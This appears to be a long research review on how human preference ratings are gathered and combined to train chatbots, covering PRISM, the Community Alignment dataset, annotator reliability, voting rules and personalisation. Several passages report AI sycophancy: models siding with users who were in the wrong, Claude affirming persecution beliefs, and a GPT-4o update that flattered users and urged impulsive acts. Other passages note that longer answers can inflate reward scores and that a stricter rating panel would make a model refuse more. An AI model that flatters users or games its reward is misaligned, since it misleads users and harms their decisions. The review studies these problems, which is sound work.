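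Participants first completed a survey about their background, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, and described their own values. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then talked to models, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, each in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, which offered two answers at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

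The slider records how strong a preference is. A participant who rates two answers 90 and 20 has a stronger preference than one who rates them 55 and 50, though both would make the same choice in a pairwise comparison. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average.

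The models' ranking depended on whom the researchers asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall. A small Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme.

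Overall, PRISM participants rated Zephyr above GPT-4, which surprised an engineer quoted in MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*. GPT-4 had done much better on Chatbot Arena, where visitors asked for more help with coding and other practical tasks. PRISM participants gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". The 50-word limit may also have hurt GPT-4 by leaving little room for the detailed answers a stronger model can write.

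Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups from the US sample, found each group's favourite model, and checked how highly other people had rated it. Larger representative groups generally made better choices. When 100 men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 White participants chose, the average rating across the population was higher than when a representative 100 did, but non-White participants were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

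No single model was most people's favourite. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the favourite in only 45% of the cases where participants saw it alongside up to three others, although that is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models.

Researchers still rely on PRISM, even though its models are out of date. *PEARL* (2026) calls it the only public dataset with lasting user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several answers per prompt. PRISM also shows how poorly a single set of scores fits varied people. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM data correctly predicted the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from people it had not seen, compared with 50% by guessing.

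Making a pooled reward model larger barely improves its accuracy on PRISM. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion. On data from Chatbot Arena, the same increase in size raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1%. Disagreement between people probably explains part of why accuracy on PRISM stays near 63%, though careless or inconsistent ratings would have the same effect.

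### Why similar answers hide preferences

A dataset can include detailed information about its annotators and still miss what they want if none of the answers they see offers it. For example, a religious annotator and a secular one who compare two secular replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" may well choose the same reply, and the data will then show them agreeing.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", in their own language, with four answers to choose from. For most prompts, the answers differed along one of the two value scales that Saakyan and colleagues used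 for their quadrants, either traditional to secular or survival to self-expression. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of the scale, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales. The countries differed little from one another, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than religion or politics. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely in English and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. Nearly all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

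The 41% figure is a rough estimate. Each person's score on a scale came from only about seven choices, so some of the spread between people is chance, whereas the researchers averaged each model's score over the full set of prompts. They also left out every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer, and those participants may have been content with what models already write. Neither limitation explains why 21 models from different companies all lean the same way while people lean different ways.

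This lean limits what annotators can express. Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. When the researchers generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the words more than the values. GPT-4o began all four of its answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!"

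Independent attempts work badly because they often include no traditional answer. If a model writes a traditional answer one time in 25, four attempts have a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 attempts, far more than anyone wants to read.

Negatively correlated sampling avoids this by making each type of answer less likely to appear again once a set includes it. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's new answers suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended taking time to talk.

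### Testing whether contrast helps training

The researchers then tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. For PRISM's opening prompts, they prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always preferred one value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred answers from the 70-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimisation to answers from the original model. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

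| Value the annotator preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Asking one model for contrasting answers improved results much more than adding 20 more models, which made little difference. This held for all but one of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was a small model that learned survival values from examples in its prompt, which did worse with contrasting answers (42.8%) than with the original PRISM ones (49.4%).

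The experiment shows that similar candidates prevent a model from learning a preference, even when the annotator would choose answers that reflect it. Because GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model. The evidence also covers only these two scales. The method relies on Llama to produce diverse answers, so any value Llama leaves out will still be missing, and annotators may sometimes have to choose between exaggerated positions that nobody holds.

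### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the choices are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

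Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Llama 3.3 wrote all the answers. Each conversation began with four answers, three that contrasted with one another and one that was the model's default. The researchers asked annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. OpenAI took the opposite approach when it selected annotators for InstructGPT. During training, some items were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant and the others were about unrelated topics, such as a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed such checks.

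Even with that budget, the panel didn't match the target population. Men made up 69% of the annotators in India. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them over video calls. About three quarters of the US annotators had a degree. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 annotators who roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

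The shared prompts also leave out many of the subjects people disagree about most, although they are the part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement. The researchers used Llama to write them and told it to avoid politics, health, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. People could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then only one person judged each answer.

Early results suggest that the dataset doesn't simply reward models for agreeing with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed 3,144 of the English choices and found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%.

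### Accounting for who made each choice

Once a dataset identifies its annotators, developers can change the formula to allow for differences between them. The simplest change adds a number, k, for each annotator's reliability:

P(choosing A) = σ(k × (rA − rB))

If A is 0.8 ahead, someone with a k of 2 chooses it 83% of the time, while someone with a k of 0.25 chooses it 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The reward model then learns more from reliable people. This has little downside as long as each annotator judges enough items, and it works well for questions like the one about South Africa's president.

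The formula works badly when people differ in values, because it still assumes one correct order of answers. In the pooling example, people in the minority choose A only 20% of the time. To fit them, the formula would need a k of about −1.7, as if they were reliably wrong. If the developer allows only positive values, their choices will be treated as guesses and given little weight. Liu and colleagues describe newer versions in which reliability varies by subject or by the annotator's background. These help when someone knows medicine but not law, though they still assume one correct order.

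Separate reward models for different groups do remove it. In the example, the minority's own reward model would score B 1.4 points higher, and a chatbot that used it would give those users B. But the developer has to know which group a user belongs to, and a small group supplies little training data.

Personal reward models go further by scoring answers differently for each person. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a whole model, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each person as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions. Suppose one function scores directness and another reassurance. Answer A scores 1.0 for directness and 0.2 for reassurance, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. For someone who weights directness at 0.8 and reassurance at 0.2, A scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.42. With the weights reversed, B scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.36. The developer needs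 to learn only the weights for each new user.

Even that can be difficult, because PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per person, and only about 10 for some, according to *EXACT* (2026). If someone preferred the more direct answer in 14 of 20 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the developer could not be sure that this person prefers directness. Many methods also require each choice to be linked to its annotator, which is a drawback for privacy. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) instead learns the shared functions from anonymous choices, then asks each new user a few questions.

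Recent tests of personalisation are not very encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models struggle to predict individual preferences. Better predictions of preferences also don't guarantee a better chatbot, although scores on that benchmark did track the quality of models' answers after training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that variational preference learning, a well-known method, has changed a system's behaviour only in simulated control tasks. In language experiments, the method was used only to predict preferences.

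### The risk of stereotyping

Orlikowski and colleagues had found that details such as age, religion or country, which developers may use when they lack other data about a person, are poor predictors of how individuals rate a text. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested seven language models by giving them a user's demographic profile. Five then gave answers closer to the average values of the user's group, but the models did this by treating members of a group as more alike than they are, and they didn't get better at telling one member from another.

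A developer who checked only group averages would see an improvement and miss that users with unusual views for their group got worse answers than before. Giving the models the user's earlier conversations instead of a profile partly reversed the effect, and tests on real conversations from PRISM supported this. However, conversations take longer to collect than a four-field form.

Another approach is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which doesn't require knowing who the participants are. The range is wide for an answer that some people love and others hate, and narrow for one that everybody finds acceptable. The developer can then avoid answers that divide people, or have the chatbot ask a question first. However, comparisons alone don't contain enough information to determine both the average score and the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with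 Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels of each answer's quality, which someone has to supply.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If a model has to serve everyone with the same behaviour, a developer can train it to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In the pooling example, count it as a success when a user gets the answer they would have chosen. The results depend on how often the model writes A:

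| How often the model writes A | Success for the majority | Success for the minority | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never | 10% | 80% | 31% |

Writing A half the time is best for the worst-off group. It raises the minority's success rate from 20% to 50%, but lowers the majority's by 40 points and the overall rate by 19. The size of the groups doesn't affect this choice, so a minority of 1% would have the same influence as one of 30%. That may be right if the minority faces serious harm, but it seems excessive if the minority only prefers shorter sentences. Whoever defines the groups also decides who gets this protection. If the candidate answers include a third that both groups find acceptable, it would be better than either.

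If each person makes only one comparison and the votes split evenly, the developer can't tell whether the population is indifferent or consists of two equal groups with strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions about how people choose. The result is theoretical and assumes unlimited data, and real annotators are noisier, but it is a good reason to keep annotator IDs.

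### Borrowing rules from elections

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers other ways to combine conflicting judgements. The rule matters a great deal, as Conitzer and colleagues show with 23 people who rank three answers:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
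| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a circle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest result, A's one-vote win over B, so B wins.

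Each answer wins under one of the rules, and no rule is right in every respect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always copies one person's ranking. Developers who train on pooled comparisons have chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and no limits on the scores it can assign, the standard reward model ranks answers exactly as Borda count does, so here it would favour C. Borda count tends to reward answers that most people find acceptable. This is useful for a general chatbot, but it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

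Near-copies also distort its results. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B. If the developer adds a copy of B with a spelling mistake, everyone prefers B to the copy. B now wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with the copy, an average of 72.5%, while A still averages 55%. B moves into first place even though most people prefer A. Language models often produce near-copies, so this could easily happen by accident. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

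Maximal lotteries do not force a circle of preferences into a ranking. The method chooses a probability for each answer so that no other answer, or mix of answers, would beat the result on average. For the 23 people above, it would choose B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, so C, Borda's winner, would appear least often. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model by training it against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that Nash learning's worst possible loss in average benefit is about as small as any method can achieve from anonymous comparisons. But training is more complicated, and two users who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason they can see.

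### Which preferences a model should serve

All these methods take people's preferences as given, but a developer may have good reasons not to follow some preferences. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want a chatbot to seem human, despite evidence that this can harm them, and people whose preferred political slant conflicts with other users' wish for neutrality. Halpern and colleagues warn that a chatbot fitted closely to one person could reinforce that person's views and narrow what they read.

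Zhang and colleagues see learning about differing preferences as a step before deciding what to do with them. They don't recommend training models to adopt every value their dataset can reveal, and they suggest limits on personalisation. For a disputed moral question, a developer could train the model to set out several views in one answer, which takes longer to read but doesn't require guessing the user's religion or politics. A user who is struggling with a loss may be better served by a model that asks whether faith is a comfort to them. Factual questions, such as who the president of South Africa is, don't need different answers for different groups.

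## When ratings do not show what people want

Real, attentive and qualified participants can still give ratings that reveal little about what they want, even though methods for combining people's preferences assume that each rating reflects a preference. In the PRISM data, one participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange ("Hello", followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?").

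In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They want developers to check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers do not always reflect real opinions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers often had little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion. Later researchers, who call such answers non-attitudes, suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

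Other people do think about the question but form a preference on the spot, based on whatever they happen to notice. This is why people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What happens | Example from PRISM | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
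| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

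They suggest four ways to tell these apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the two answers, or asking several questions about the same value. Someone with a stable preference should answer in much the same way each time.

None of these checks shows whether people understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. They will disagree about which answer is more helpful, even if all three value information, comfort and practical advice equally, and each can still be consistent in their own ratings. Researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups answer a whole set of questions to find these differences.

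### Asking the same person twice

Most preference datasets don't deliberately have people rate the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar items. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%). In 44 of those, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

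These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the 44 cases include only people who had already contradicted themselves. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. Some cases may simply reflect comparisons with other answers. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to each opening message, so a participant could have rated the same greeting 100 next to poor alternatives and 10 next to better ones.

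The paper also states that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%, and it seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Pairing up the four answers to every opening message in PRISM would produce up to 48,066 pairs. If the 44,000 pairs came from this, most of the "conflicts" are raters giving different scores to different answers, as they should.

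The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is better suited to comparing one person's ratings. In it, 100 Prolific participants rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI model was, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote requests at many levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this set and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. A participant's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In one equivalent pair, both requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. On average, participants rated the first version 15 points higher, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. For each of the other two equivalent pairs, the average ratings were within about a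 point of each other, so individual differences mostly cancelled out.

The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms, that 35.7% of similar pairs received inconsistent ratings, is too high because it includes the four pairs in which the researchers themselves judged one request to be worse than the other.

### Who is lost when inconsistent raters are removed

An obvious response is to drop the least consistent annotators. To see what would happen, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each participant:

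inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

They then split the participants at the median. According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points.

The paper's detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the panel, and the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

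To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from the whole panel, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. Even the 11.3% may partly reflect chance, since any two groups of five can disagree about a borderline request. The researchers did not compare it with the effect of dropping a random half of the panel.

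It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Suppose two people rate five privacy requests that range from harmless to dangerous. One gives 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95, and the other 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of ratings have a variance of 800 for both people, their ratios are about 0.03 and 1. The filter would keep the first person and drop the second, who may simply have noticed how much the requests differed.

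Age, gender, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so this filter would probably not remove a particular demographic group, although an analysis of 97 people could miss small differences. It would remove people with more lenient views, and a model trained on the remaining, stricter panel's judgements would probably refuse more requests. The strict raters' consistency doesn't make them right, since someone who objected to every question about drugs would also be consistent.

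Filtering on repeated items would be fairer, but it can still remove people who are reasonably unsure. Suppose someone leans towards answer A and chooses it three times out of four. The chance that they make the same choice twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. With 20 repeated items the margin of error is about 22 points, so a developer could not tell these two people apart. Yet the first person's preference is real, and a hundred such people would clearly favour A.

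Ghafouri and colleagues agree that weak preferences can be worth training on. They also say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

Guessing in pairwise comparisons is also less harmful than it looks, because it pulls a result towards a tie without reversing it. But a mistake that most raters share can reverse a result, and adding more raters doesn't correct it.

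### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can also be unaware of their own errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 Prolific participants to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After half of their choices, a new page showed them only the answer they had picked and asked them to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other answer instead. Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

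One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu's experiment shows that a sensible written reason is weak evidence that the person chose an answer for that reason, or chose it at all. It doesn't show that 91% of human judgements are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation, and Wu's participants could no longer see both answers when they wrote their reasons. Some may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps afterwards.

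Wrong labels are also hard to detect later. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset, then trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would easily overlook. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, which guides training, fell more sharply, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one.

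The effect also depended on which pairs had errors. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators are probably least sure about the pairs with small gaps.

AI judges have a different weakness. When Wu correctly named a model's choice and then said the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. But when Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected.

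### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Raters often favour longer answers, as the Rwandan doctors did slightly. A longer answer may be more complete, so this preference is not necessarily a bias. In Wu's experiment, though, the correlation between an answer's length and its score from the reward model rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed at random. Random errors contain no information about quality, so the reward model probably relied more on length as the labels became less reliable. A chatbot trained on such scores can raise them just by writing longer answers.

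Agreeable answers are a bigger concern because people can like them and be worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user. On average, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

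The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

| Measure | Effect of agreeable answers, compared with critical ones |
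|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answer | 9–15% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |
| Messages to the other person with an apology or admission of fault | 50%, compared with 75% |

A developer who collected only the quality ratings would have trained the model to take the user's side. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person rather than an AI had written them, but this belief made no difference to their judgements of the conflict.

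The study compared supportive answers only with critical ones, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a neutral answer. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made up with anyone. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise. This is less of a concern in the imagined conflicts, where forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

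*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's Claude. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted, and in others it confidently labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on the user's description of them.

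Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave the flagged ones a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show how many people felt this way.

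### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic model after relying too heavily on this kind of approval. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

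The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The click scores are the same in both cases, and clicks may still be useful for catching bad answers.

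OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It described no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

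The testers were in a better position than users to notice the sycophancy. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging one answer, which may be pleasant and even reasonable, while someone who spends hours with a model and knows how it is supposed to behave can notice that it praises everything. But the testers had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so it is easier to side with them in hindsight.

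In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second, it said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when user tests looked good.

Neither account includes evidence that these measures work. Long-term satisfaction may not be enough, because someone can stay happy for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

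### Better ways of asking

The cheapest remedy is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random but not to rank careful annotators. At a repeat rate of 5–8%, each person must rate a few hundred items to reach that number. In a panel study where people make only a handful of comparisons, researchers can use repeats to measure how stable the answers are overall, but not to identify unreliable participants.

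For more important datasets, the researchers would add reworded versions of some items. For the most important, they would have the same people rate 20–30% of items again after one or two weeks, and interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the questions. This would raise the cost by at least half.

Adding an "unsure" option is another inexpensive change. Including "I don't know" in surveys can change the results dramatically, and the many ties on trust and safety in the HUMAINE study suggest that participants would use it. Developers would have to assure paid annotators that choosing it won't count against them, or they may avoid it.

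Annotators' stated reasons are less reliable than they seem, since Wu's participants easily justified answers they had rejected. Reasons can still show that two people understand "helpful" differently. Wu suggested having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but did not test this.

People who use a model for longer before rating it should find it easier to notice patterns such as constant praise. But more conversation alone is not enough, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment still preferred the agreeable chatbot after eight rounds. The Claude users who regretted their messages did so only after sending them, which suggests asking people to rate again once they have acted on the advice, perhaps a week or a month later. Some will have stopped responding by then, and those who remain may be the most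 satisfied.

Developers can also measure outcomes directly, and the case for this is stronger. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the messages participants wrote revealed a harm that the quality ratings did not show. Outcomes are easiest to measure when the goal is clear, such as exchanging the right thermostat. For personal advice, someone has to decide what a good outcome is, and an apology is not always one. A developer could therefore report ratings and outcomes separately and investigate when they conflict.

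Expert review can catch what users miss, but in April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with a launch despite experts' unease because the numbers were favourable. The experts' judgement would have been easier to act on if OpenAI had, in advance, asked them to look for specific problems, including sycophancy, and decided how much concern would delay a launch. Experts are also few and can share blind spots, so their approval shouldn't override clear signs that users are struggling.

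Letting raters discuss an item before they settle on a judgement may help when they have real but unsettled views. The six doctors in the Rwandan study resolved most of their large disagreements this way. But they may have agreed because they corrected mistakes, or because some deferred to a more senior or confident colleague. Recording each person's rating before and after discussion would at least show who changed their mind.

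## Using participants' feedback to correct misread context

Participants can find a failure without showing the developer how to fix it, and a fix can work for the people who tested it but not for others. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that participants find failures, that their feedback improves the behaviour tested, and that the improvement also helps people unlike the participants.

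### One failure, from discovery to retest

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) describes how a team at Google developed the Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks people about their situation when they ask a health question. The team first interviewed 10 people as they used two early versions. Eight preferred the version that only asked questions for several turns before answering, and all 10 answered its questions. But participants also wanted advice on managing a condition, which the chatbot was not built to give. The team broadened its scope and had it give an immediate answer along with its questions.

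In the next study, only one of 10 participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. Others changed the subject or asked for more detail about something in the answer. Interviews suggested that participants had not always noticed the questions or thought they mattered, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". The answers were long, people scanned them, and the questions came sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. From the conversations alone, a developer might have concluded instead that people dislike being questioned.

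The team then refined the chatbot so that its questions always came at the end, and tried a layout that put the answer in a separate column. Twelve new participants tested this. Six preferred two columns and four preferred one, but all of them wanted the answer visible from the start instead of behind a button.

Finally, 130 other people discussed their own health questions with the finished Wayfinding AI and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built on. They used the two in random order without knowing which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, tailoring and understanding their goals, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

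The interviews are good evidence that participants can reveal a failure and its cause. The evidence for the fix is weaker, because the 130 people compared the new chatbot with an untuned model, not with the version that had failed. The layout and the model's behaviour also changed together, so either could explain the result. Participants rated their experience, but nobody checked whether they got better health information.

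### Deciding what a complaint means

Reviewers can't rely on users to point out every failure. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models learn each night from users' reactions to their work. One test used τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark described earlier, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done its task. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted as good examples were failures where the customer had thanked the agent.

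A complaint can also reflect one person's wishes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on that complaint might give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question.

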